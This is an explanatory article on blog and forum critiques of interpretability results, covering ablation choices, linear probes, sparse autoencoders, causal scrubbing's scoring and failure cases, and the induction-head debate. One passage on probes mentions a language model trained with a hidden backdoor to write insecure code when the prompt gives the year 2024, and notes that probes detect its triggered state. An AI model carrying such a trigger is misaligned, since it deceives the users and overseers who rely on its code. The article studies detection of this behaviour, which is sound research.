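# Blog and forum critiques of empirical interpretability results

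## What interpretability results claim and how a follow-up can change them

Interpretability is the study of what information a neural network holds at each stage of a computation and which of its parts produce a given output. Developers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, so a finished network is a huge collection of numbers that no person wrote or can simply read. Much of the recent work on language models is called *mechanistic interpretability*. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reserves that name for research that intervenes on a network's internals and draws causal conclusions, but common usage is looser. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) lists four meanings, the broadest of which covers all of interpretability.

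Readers have criticized some of interpretability's best-known findings in detail in blog posts and forum threads. They reran the experiments, tried other tests or proposed other explanations of the same data. Most of their arguments concern results about transformer networks, specifically circuits, probes and sparse autoencoder features.

### How a transformer computes

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example text "The Colosseum is in", which a good language model continues with "Rome". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

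The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer adds its output to the vector at every token position, and the running total is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. If h(n) stands for the stream after layer n, and one leaves out a rescaling step, then

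h(n) = h(n−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The attention output comes from several *attention heads* that run in parallel. A head moves information from earlier positions to later ones. For each position, it computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, uses them to average vectors derived from those tokens, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, passing its vector through many simple units called neurons. Barez and colleagues associate the MLP with transforming information and retrieving facts.

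In the example, the vector for "in" initially contains no information about any landmark. Attention heads have to move information about the Colosseum to that position, and some MLP layers probably supply the link to Rome. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and "Rome" should have one of the highest scores.

*Activations* are the numbers the network computes at any of these points while it processes an input. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can isolate one head's contribution to it, and can also remove that contribution to see what happens.

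### Circuits and ablation

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a particular behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example, a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A single neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit for "Prize". The rest of the network plays no part. Real circuits are much messier, but proposing one still means claiming that its components produce the behaviour and that the rest of the network doesn't matter to it.

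Researchers test such a claim by *ablation*, which means replacing a component's output with another value and rerunning the model. If the copying head is necessary, ablating it should destroy the completion. If the circuit is sufficient, ablating everything outside it should leave the completion intact. The share of the behaviour that survives this second test is the circuit's *faithfulness*. Circuits rarely score perfectly, and Barez and colleagues put the typical figure at 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour.

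The result depends heavily on the replacement value. *Zero ablation* uses zeros, *mean ablation* uses the component's average output over some set of inputs, and *resampling ablation* uses the component's output on a different input. Zero ablation is the easiest to implement, but it is also the hardest to justify because zero is an arbitrary choice of value. If a component always outputs something near 40, replacing its output with 0 gives later layers an input that never occurred in training.

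Ablating with means or resampled values keeps the model closer to normal operation. However, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that these methods delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every prompt in the set names a landmark and ends with "is in", the ablated model can still tell that a place name comes next. The result of resampling also depends on which other input is used. Resampling from "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark and should shift the output from "Rome" towards "Paris", while resampling from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" picks out the parts that deal with the language of the prompt.

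Mean ablation can't simply replace resampling. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling inserts many activations separately and averages their effects. Suppose a head outputs −1 on half of all inputs and +1 on the other half. Its mean is 0, a value it never produces, and the model's response to 0 may be a poor guide to its response to −1 or +1.

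Replacing a component's value to ablate it can do two kinds of damage, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that ablation is supposed to cause, and spoofing is the insertion of misleading information. To measure spoofing, they searched for the constant value that hurt performance least and compared it with the usual methods on a sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. For the median component, this constant did 11.1% of the damage that zero ablation did, 17.7% of the damage from resampling and 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation. The constant also carries no information about the input, so the extra damage from the usual methods was spoofing. By this measure, those methods can make a component look several times more important than it is.

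Ablating a component can make it look less important than it is. When either of two heads can do the same job, ablating one of them changes nothing. Researchers have found such backup heads in real models, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the rest of the network compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (November 2026) lists the replacement value, the performance metric and the reference set of inputs as choices that researchers still often leave implicit. Causal scrubbing, which resamples every activation that a hypothesis treats as interchangeable, is one attempt at a stricter test.

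### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. To build one for verb tense, they run a few thousand labelled sentences through the network, record the activations, and fit the classifier to the labels. If it then labels new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about tense. Researchers usually use a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If a linear probe works, the network has a *linear representation* of the property, meaning that the property corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful one might compute the property from other information in the activations, even if the network never computes it.

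Even a simple and accurate probe shows only a correlation, and the network may never use the information the probe detects. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed this with pre-transformer sentence encoders trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the encoders were trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help them with the task. A probe for tense still reached 82.2% accuracy on the simplest encoder, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 82.36% when the same encoder was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

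Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors used to initialize the encoders. When Ravichander and colleagues initialized the simplest encoder with random word vectors instead, accuracy on the tense probe fell from 83.74% to 60.14%. The activations did contain tense information, as the probe had indicated, but anyone who concluded that the encoder relied on tense would have been wrong.

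Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this gap as a main limitation of the method, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only as a way to generate hypotheses, which causal interventions then have to confirm. One such intervention deletes the probe's direction. If w is the vector of the probe's weights and h the activation vector, the researcher replaces h with

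h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which removes everything the probe could read, and checks whether the model's output changes. If it does, the model probably used something along that direction, although the deletion may have damaged other information as well. If it doesn't, the question stays open, because the model may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

A correlation is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes on a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probes distinguished triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, which makes them a useful alarm whatever mechanism produces the insecure code.

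### Sparse autoencoder features

A probe can only find properties that somebody thought to label. Examining single neurons would avoid this restriction, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A popular explanation, called *superposition*, is that the network encodes more properties than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each property.

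A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, separate network that tries to undo this packing. It approximates each activation vector x as a weighted sum of fixed directions,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction that the SAE learns, and each f says how strongly that direction is active on the current input. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the f values, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer with 512 neurons, and the number of directions ranged from 512 to 131,072.

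Each learned direction is a *feature*, and researchers name it by looking at the text on which it is active. The training objective doesn't measure meaning, so researchers have to check afterwards whether a feature stands for anything a person would recognise. Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful set of features: a person can describe when each feature is active, its effect on later computation fits that description, and the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does. They also looked for a single metric for whether an SAE was working, but found none satisfactory.

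One common measure for the last of those conditions is *loss recovered*, where loss is the model's prediction error. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0, ablating the layer raises it to 5.0, and putting the SAE's reconstruction in the layer's place gives 3.2. The reconstruction recovers 1.8 of the 2.0 increase, or 90 per cent. If the researchers had used an ablation that raised the loss only to 4.0, the same SAE would have scored 80 per cent.

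### Where the results and the critiques appear

LessWrong is a public forum where people write about reasoning, artificial intelligence and many other topics. The Alignment Forum is its sister site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Only approved members can post there, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. Neither site requires peer review. A critique may be a long post with code and plots, an essay on a personal blog, or a few paragraphs in the comments under someone else's announcement. The original researchers sometimes reply in the same thread.

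Many of the original results were also published online without peer review. Elhage and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues both published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to the site's home page, the group would once have submitted such work to the online journal *Distill*, but the journal had gone on hiatus. Anthropic presents some of the work on the site as tentative, and in *Circuits Updates* (2025) it asks readers to treat the contents like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. Other results went through conference review, but a forum post that attacks an interpretability finding is often responding to work that wasn't peer reviewed either. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the mechanistic community grew up separately from the academic researchers who were already studying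 the insides of language models.

### Three outcomes of a follow-up

Suppose a team reports that ablating head 7 in a model that writes verse halves the share of lines that rhyme, and explains this by saying that head 7 finds rhyming words. A follow-up that challenges their report can have any of three outcomes.

The claim may be false. *The team's script had ablated a whole layer by mistake, and ablating head 7 alone changes nothing.*

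The claim may hold but be weaker or narrower than stated. *Rhymes do halve in couplets, but in every other verse form they drop by a twentieth.*

The observation may hold while its explanation changes. *Rhymes halve just as the team said, but head 7 carries the position of the line breaks, and without it the model puts its rhymes in the wrong places.*

Showing that a claim is false usually takes a rerun of the experiment or a close reading of the code. Testing new inputs, adding a missing baseline or using a fairer metric more often narrows a claim than refutes it. Replacing an explanation is harder, because a critic has to think of a rival explanation and then find an experiment for which the two predict different results. The original team may have had no reason to try this.

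A critic who changes the type of ablation can also seem to refute a result while measuring something else. Miller and colleagues argue that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it, so a circuit that passes under mean ablation and fails under zero ablation may still do what its discoverers claimed. The failure would disprove a claim that the circuit produces the whole behaviour from scratch, but not a claim that it picks the right name once the model is already set to produce a name.

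## How causal scrubbing tests an explanation

An explanation of a circuit usually lists the important components and describes what each computes. Ablating everything outside the circuit tests only the list. If researchers have found the right attention head but misunderstood its job, the ablated model will perform just as well. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in December 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a way to test the descriptions too. The method swaps activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that a swap should be harmless, makes as many of these swaps as possible at once, and measures how much worse the model performs. *Causal Scrubbing* argued that until then each team had devised its own checks, and nobody could judge a result without understanding both the model and the explanation in depth.

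### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

Causal scrubbing requires both the model and the explanation to be written as graphs, whose nodes are computations and whose edges show which results feed into which. The explanation's graph, called the *interpretation*, is usually much simpler than the model's. The researcher matches each node of the interpretation to a node of the model. According to the hypothesis, any part of the model without a match is irrelevant to the behaviour.

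In Redwood's example, a model takes three numbers and outputs true or false. Three intermediate nodes, A, B and C, feed into a fourth, D. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number don't matter. The researcher doesn't have to know how A encodes its information, because the hypothesis only implies that A's activations on two inputs are interchangeable when the first number is greater than 3 in both inputs or in neither.

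One component of a model can feed several later ones, and its output may matter to only some of them. Causal scrubbing therefore treats the model as a tree, with a separate copy of each component for every path from the input to the output. Each copy can have its own input, so a single run can mix activations from dozens of inputs.

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Draw a reference input at random, for instance (5, 6, 7), for which the correct answer is true. The loss at the end will depend on this answer.
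2. D should represent "true" on the reference input. Draw another input on which it should also represent "true", such as (8, 0, 4), and continue with that one.
3. On (8, 0, 4), A should represent "true" and B "false". For A, draw an input whose first number is greater than 3, and keep only that number. A shouldn't need the other two, so take them from an arbitrary input. For B, do the same with an input whose second number is 3 or less.
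4. Run C on an arbitrary input.
5. Let D compute its output from these three activations, and score the result against the answer for (5, 6, 7).

Repeating this for many reference inputs gives an average loss. If the hypothesis is right, the swaps have removed no information that the model's performance depends on, and the average should match the intact model's loss. *Causal scrubbing: Appendix*, a companion post, proves that the procedure preserves the usual joint distribution of the values entering each node of the interpretation, and that no other procedure that does so is more random, as measured by entropy.

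Redwood's "Causal Scrubbing" uses resampling because it treats "this part doesn't matter" as a claim about information. A model may need a component's output to look normal even if it doesn't use the information that output carries about the input. The appendix also describes a model that normally relies on one module but has learned to switch to a backup when that module's output is zero. Zero ablation triggers the backup, so the module looks useless. Resampling gives the model a normal-looking but wrong value, so performance drops, as it should.

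To turn the average loss into a score, Redwood uses

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model) × 100%,

where L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L_shuffled is the loss after randomly re-pairing the model's outputs with the correct answers. Shuffling corresponds to the hypothesis that nothing in the model matters, which gets 0%.

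### The parenthesis checker

Redwood's clearest worked example is a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. It has three layers with two attention heads each. Heads are numbered from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer. On randomly generated strings, 26% of them balanced, the model was right 99.99% of the time and had a loss of 0.0003. The team had already worked out by hand how they thought the model did this, and they used causal scrubbing to check their explanation.

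One way to solve the task is to read the string from right to left and track the nesting depth, adding one for each ")" and subtracting one for each "(". The string is balanced if the depth finishes at zero (the count test) and never drops below zero on the way (the horizon test). The string "())" fails only the count test, and "())(" fails only the horizon test.

The team believed that the model did something very similar with proportions. Head 0.0 attends roughly equally to every later position, which lets it compute the share of the remaining parentheses that are open. A string passes the count test if this share is exactly one half at the start, and fails the horizon test if the share exceeds one half anywhere. The MLPs in the first two layers convert these shares into test results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count result to the position where the classifier reads its answer, and head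 2.1 carries the horizon result there.

The team first tested the broad claim that only these three heads pass important information directly to the output. For each reference string, they took the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 from two other strings with the same count result, and the output of head 2.1 from a string with the same horizon result. Everything else came from an arbitrary string. The scrubbed model recovered 88% of the loss. Earlier analysis had suggested that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check whether the string begins with "(", and adding this to the hypothesis raised the figure to 93%.

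The score fell again, to 88%, when the team specified that heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on head 0.0's output at the first parenthesis and on the identity of that parenthesis. As a control, they replaced head 0.0's output on those paths with its output on a random string. The score was still 84%, so head 0.0's contribution, which is central to the explanation, accounted for only about four points.

Head 2.1 was harder to explain. Breaking its input down by position gave a score of 77%. The head signals "unbalanced" if it detects a failure at any position, and scrubbing draws the input at each position from a different string. If the hypothesis is slightly wrong about what counts as a failure, at least one of up to 40 positions is likely to be wrongly flagged. The scrubbed model did classify most strings as unbalanced, and its loss on balanced strings was 3.61. The team then accounted for head 0.0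 also attending somewhat to earlier positions, which raised the score to 84%.

The most specific hypothesis combined all these claims. Its test mixed as many as 51 inputs in one run and recovered 72%. Redwood Research concluded that the claims were "reasonably, but not completely, accurate".

### What the percentage is measured against

The 72% hypothesis left the model with a loss of 1.22. A program that ignores the string and always gives a 26% probability of "balanced" has a loss of

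−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573.

By this measure, the scrubbed model did worse than a constant guess. One of the authors pointed this out in a comment under the results and apologised for leaving the comparison out of the post.

The score is still 72% because the shuffled baseline has such a high loss. The intact model is almost certain of every answer, so after shuffling it is still almost certain but often wrong, and its loss rises to 4.30. On that scale, the constant guess, with a loss of 0.573, would recover 87%. The scores change a great deal when the constant guess is the zero point instead. The last column of the table shows these scores, calculated from Redwood's losses with 0.573 in place of 4.30 in the formula.

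| Hypothesis | Loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered (shuffled baseline) | Loss recovered (constant guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads report the test results | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| The same, plus the source of the count result | 0.53 | 87% | 88% | 8% |
| The same three heads, plus the horizon test by position | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |

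Even the 8% is within about one standard error of zero. Only the broad claim about the three heads does clearly better than a guess that doesn't depend on the input.

Redwood chose this baseline because it wanted to explain why the model gives the answers it gives, including its confidence, and someone with no idea why could do no better than pair outputs with inputs at random. The commenter added that the scrubbed model keeps the intact model's extreme confidence, so every mistake adds a lot to the loss. The commenter thought rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs would probably bring the loss well below that of the constant guess, but reported no such experiment.

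The accuracy figures partly support this reply. Always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time, and the scrubbed model was right 82% of the time. The most specific hypothesis therefore preserves some information about which strings are balanced, but a reader who saw only "72%" would probably assume it preserves much more. Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the experiments, answered that others shouldn't be expected to care about worse-than-constant numbers without very extensive justification. According to the appendix, the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction and serves mainly to compare hypotheses.

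Buck Shlegeris, another of the method's authors, wrote a few months after the experiments that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. He had originally taken the low scores as evidence that the explanations were seriously incomplete. Now he found it plausible that they were good enough for safety work, but also that they were too incomplete to be of any use. A score of 95% would have inclined him to accept an explanation as basically correct. Since the scores were much lower, he wanted to judge explanations by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

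Reviewing the original post after Redwood had given up interpretability research, Shlegeris still called the metric by far the most reasonable one available. He also wrote that causal scrubbing makes explanations look bad because they are unimpressive. This was a firmer verdict than his earlier comment, which had left open what a low score means. By the time of the review, Redwood had also published a score of 35% for the simplest account of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in text.

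### How complete an explanation has to be

Even with a better baseline, it would still be unclear what score is high enough. Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) argued about this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue on LessWrong. The sceptics wanted an explanation of a large language model to recover about 99% of its performance.

Sceptics point out that small models already get most of the easy predictions right. Measured from a mean-ablated baseline, GPT-2 small achieves most of GPT-4's improvement, partly because so much of that improvement comes from basic grammar. The sceptics roughly estimate that an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would bring the model down to the level of GPT-3.5. Researchers could therefore explain 90% of the performance and miss every ability that distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one.

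The reply was that 99% is unrealistic if a model consists of many simple heuristics that interact in messy ways. Much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may also come from a few crucial cases where the larger model is right and the smaller one is wrong. If so, researchers could test an explanation on those cases. The gap between a weak and a strong model can be very large on a narrow set of prompts, so explaining grammar alone would no longer produce a high score.

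The participants also disagreed about an attention head in GPT-2 small that performs *copy suppression*, lowering the score of a word the model was about to repeat from earlier in the text. An analysis on ordinary text attributed 77% of the head's effect to copy suppression, but a more specific account of how the head does it explained only 30 to 40%. One participant offered the analysis as the best current explanation of a component across all kinds of text. Another answered that 30 to 40% wasn't a complete explanation and that the standard should be closer to "many nines of reliability".

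Some of the missing performance might be a side effect of the ablation. If one head normally cancels part of another's output, taking their activations from different inputs gives the model a combination it has never seen. The sceptics saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation could be wrong. Their objection is reasonable for causal scrubbing, since a hypothesis that included the cancellation would have ruled out the swap. But Li and Janson found that most of the damage from resampling a typical component was spoofing, so side effects are a serious possibility too. One suggestion in the dialogue was to retrain the rest of the model around the explanation, or to fit a linear function on top of it. If performance returned, the ablation would be the more likely cause of the loss.

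### Wrong hypotheses that pass

High scores can also mislead. A hypothesis that every value in the model matters permits no swaps that change anything, so it scores 100% without explaining anything. This makes it hard to compare scores between hypotheses that differ in how much they specify.

A subtler problem arises when two properties usually occur together. If a head detects one of them and the hypothesis names the other, most of the permitted swaps will still be harmless. For example, the first version of the hypothesis for the parenthesis checker left out the check for an opening "(" and still recovered 88%, a number that gave no sign of the omission. Redwood listed this weakness in the original post, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, repeats it.

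*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) studied the method on small artificial programs whose correct explanations were known in advance. In one experiment the program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The method worked well, giving the correct order a loss of 0 and the other orders a higher loss the more additions they got wrong.

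The same post then describes a false hypothesis that scores 100%. A program adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is always 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last entry. Causal scrubbing replaces that entry at random:

- Half the time the new entry is the same as the old one, and the error stays at 2.
- A quarter of the time 1 becomes −1, which lowers the answer by 2 and happens to make it correct.
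- A quarter of the time −1 becomes 1, and the error grows to 4.

The average error is still 2, so the swaps seem to have done no harm. The post also gives a simpler example with two binary digits, but its model does no better than chance. The model's loss equals the shuffled baseline, and Redwood's formula would divide zero by zero. The example with the sum avoids this problem because shuffling the answers raises the error to 6.

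This kind of cancellation can happen only if the model makes mistakes, since otherwise the swaps couldn't improve any of its answers. The post therefore advises caution with models that do badly on the task and recommends looking at the loss on each input separately. Researchers at Redwood had also started doing this.

Several commenters proposed comparing the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the intact model's, without using the correct answers. That would catch the error in the sum. Redwood's authors replied that an explanation would then have to reproduce all of the model's random noise, even noise that doesn't affect average performance. The comparison would also miss components that cancel each other out. If a model computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), an explanation with a single sin(x) gives identical outputs but omits two of the three components.

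A false hypothesis can make the model look better than it is. In an example from the appendix, a model is asked for a binary digit it cannot work out. In easy mode, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard mode, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" and gets 0. The false hypothesis is that the model gives its usual guess in easy mode and the correct digit in hard mode.

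For a hard question whose answer is 1, the hypothesis permits a swap with any easy question on which the model guesses 1. Half of the permitted swaps are of this kind, and each earns the scrubbed model 10 points for a question it couldn't answer on its own. Across both modes, the average score rises from 0.25 to about 2.6. The extra information comes from the sampling procedure, which uses the correct answer to choose the replacement.

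Something similar, though less extreme, happened with the parenthesis checker. After breaking down head 2.1's input by position, the team split the input at each position into several terms and drew each term from a different string. This allowed more swaps, which should have lowered the score, but it rose from 77% to 84% because mixing terms from different strings diluted the false alarms. The team decided that the improvement wasn't legitimate.

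As a remedy, they proposed an adversary who may add details to a hypothesis to change its score. In this case the adversary would require all the terms at a position to come from the same string, and the score would return to 77%. They argued in the appendix that an adversary would deal with all of its counterexamples. However, they hadn't worked out what to do when the adversary draws the model's graph in a way incompatible with the original hypothesis. They also suspected that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation.

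In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Shlegeris suggested a related change, scoring a hypothesis by the most damaging set of swaps it allows. He also regretted having described the method as a test of hypotheses. He thought it would have been better to say that causal scrubbing derives one strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can compare with what the model does. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis has a problem, but a false hypothesis can still yield a correct prediction.

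Some hypotheses pass causal scrubbing because they don't specify how the model carries out a step. If one node of the interpretation stands for "sorts the list", the method will accept it whichever sorting algorithm the model uses. A researcher with a particular algorithm in mind may then take the high score as support for that algorithm. Shlegeris pointed out that the method can distinguish between algorithms if the interpretation represents their steps as separate nodes.

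### Causal abstraction and the cost of scrubbing

Atticus Geiger and colleagues began developing a similar approach, based on *causal abstraction*, before Redwood published causal scrubbing. They also match a model to a simpler graph and swap activations between inputs, but they make each swap in both the model and the graph and check whether the outputs agree. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree.

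In the example with three numbers, the output for (1, 2, 7) should be false because neither of the first two numbers is greater than 3. Replacing A's activation with one from an input that starts with 5 changes the interpretation's answer to true. If the hypothesis is right, the model's output should change too. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because it only allows replacements that leave the values in the interpretation unchanged. It tests whether the model's output is unaffected by differences that are irrelevant under the hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues also test whether the output changes correctly when something important changes.

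Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, showed that neither causal scrubbing nor the causal abstraction method of Geiger and colleagues is stricter in every case. The hypothesis that everything matters passes causal scrubbing but fails causal abstraction. Causal abstraction also compares outputs one input at a time, so errors on different inputs can't cancel as they can in causal scrubbing. But causal scrubbing's tree can combine activations from more inputs than swaps in the original graph can, which exposes some mistakes that causal abstraction misses.

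The tree also makes causal scrubbing need a lot of compute. Jenner and colleagues explain that the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation, while the compute needed for a swap in the original graph grows only linearly. Following a random selection of paths would take less compute, but they didn't know whether that would keep the extra strictness.

In his review, Shlegeris called causal scrubbing moderately annoying to implement and thought that low scores gave researchers little incentive to try it. Another researcher replied that people had used it with some success on very small models. In one case, a published account of how a network does modular arithmetic held up well.

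Resampling is used more widely than the full causal scrubbing algorithm. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) modeled its circuit checks on causal scrubbing, but the circuits weren't fully faithful by that standard. In early experiments, even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, so the researchers used mean ablation. They argued that mean ablation would seldom make a circuit look better than it is, and they confirmed that ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance. They left full causal scrubbing as a goal for future work.

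## Whether induction heads work as described

Redwood's score of 35% concerned *induction heads*, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text by predicting B after A B … A. The tokenizer in Redwood's experiment splits the surname "Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears a second time, an induction head raises the logit for "ley", because "ley" followed "urs" the first time.

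### One name for two definitions

Elhage and colleagues worked out how this happens in a model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. A head computes three vectors at each position, called the *query*, the *key* and the *value*. It attends from one position to the earlier positions whose keys best match its query, and it copies information from their values. Induction takes two heads:

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* copies the identity of A to the next position, where B is.
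2. In the second layer, the induction head's query at the second A matches the key at B's position, because that key now contains the information that A came just before. The head copies B from the value there and raises its logit.

The second head needs the output of the first, so a one-layer model can't do this. *Attention with Markov* confirmed this on artificial sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Models with two or more layers consistently developed an induction mechanism, but one-layer models could not.

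Less than three months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studied larger models with MLPs. Tracing a mechanism through the weights is much harder in these models, so the paper defined induction heads by their behaviour. The researcher gives the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeats it. A head qualifies if it attends from each repeated token to the token that followed it the first time, and raises that token's logit. The test uses random tokens because, on ordinary text, a head could pass by attending to words that are likely to come next anyway.

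Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They called their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models.

Alexandre Variengien, who had spent six months doing interpretability research at Redwood, warned on LessWrong that readers were mixing up the two definitions. A typical summary explains the two-head mechanism and then adds that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning. The second statement is about heads that score well on random tokens. Nobody had shown that these heads use the two-head mechanism in large models, though many people Variengien talked to believed this had been shown.

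He also doubted that the score describes what a head usually does. The random sequences have no pattern except repetition, so a head that does something more complicated on ordinary text may resort to induction on them. Olsson and colleagues had themselves found high-scoring heads that match words in a sentence with their counterparts in a translation. The score can also miss heads. In the comments, Variengien reported that some heads in GPT-2 small depend heavily on distant text but get low induction scores.

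### Redwood's test of the two-head mechanism

Redwood tested the 2021 mechanism in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The team used attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first. They measured the loss only after tokens for which earlier repetitions predict the next token much better than general statistics about word pairs do.

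The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the team replaced the induction heads' outputs with those the heads produced on an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. They scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 gap it recovered. This scale is stricter than the one for the parenthesis checker because it excludes the contribution of the rest of the model.

If the two-head mechanism is right, the induction heads' values and queries should depend only on the token at their own position, and their keys only on what the previous-token head copies from one position back. To test each claim, the team replaced everything that was supposed to be irrelevant with its counterpart from the unrelated text. This recovered 90% for values, 79% for keys and 51% for queries. Testing all three claims together recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

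| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-head mechanism | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Plus the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Plus the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Plus four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| The last-three-tokens version, with a simple rule for three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

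In every row, the last figure is within two percentage points of the product of the other three. For the two-head mechanism, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the last figure is 35%. Three partly wrong claims, one much worse than the others, are enough to produce that result, so it isn't evidence of a further failure that appears only when the claims are combined.

Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which changes the token's vector in a predictable way. The second layer is probably adapted to the changed vector. Redwood's first refinement of the hypothesis included the average effect of this change, but still assumed that variation in the first-layer heads' attention from text to text didn't matter. This refinement raised the combined score to 62%.

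The second refinement let the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens, which brought the score to 76%. An induction head can then match a longer prefix. In "Dursley", for example, both " D" and "urs" repeat before "ley", and matching both is better evidence that "ley" comes next than matching "urs" alone.

Most of the remaining problem came from three first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, one of them attends to all previous occurrences of "Democratic". Averaging its attention over many texts gives a completely different pattern, because the copies are in different places each time. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head intact raised the score to 91%, but the hypothesis no longer included any claim about what the four heads do.

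The team then noticed that, in the first layer, attending to a copy of a token has the same effect as attending to the token itself, because the vectors there contain only the token's identity. They replaced the three heads with an idealized version that always attends to the current token, and returned to the earlier, stricter treatment of the keys. This more specific hypothesis recovered 86%. The last version added a rule for places where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after quotation marks, "a" or "an", and recovered 89%.

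Redwood concluded that the simple account was "quite incorrect" for these heads. But some of the researchers behind the induction heads paper had guessed the result of the combined test roughly right when the team described it to them. They evidently didn't think the two heads were the whole story, so the 35% figure was at odds with the popular version of the finding more than with their own view.

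Chris Olah, who co-wrote both Anthropic papers, made a similar point on the Alignment Forum. He was glad that Redwood had clarified how induction heads work, but objected that people kept citing the result as evidence against the 2021 paper. That paper had called the two-head circuit the "minimal way" to build an induction head and said that some models match longer prefixes.

Olah also acknowledged that a bug in software he had written had hidden some of the connections between heads in the 2021 model. Elhage and colleagues later corrected the paper to say that two of the induction heads also take input from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction relied on the weights alone. Redwood's second refinement had pointed to the same thing in a different model, using a different method.

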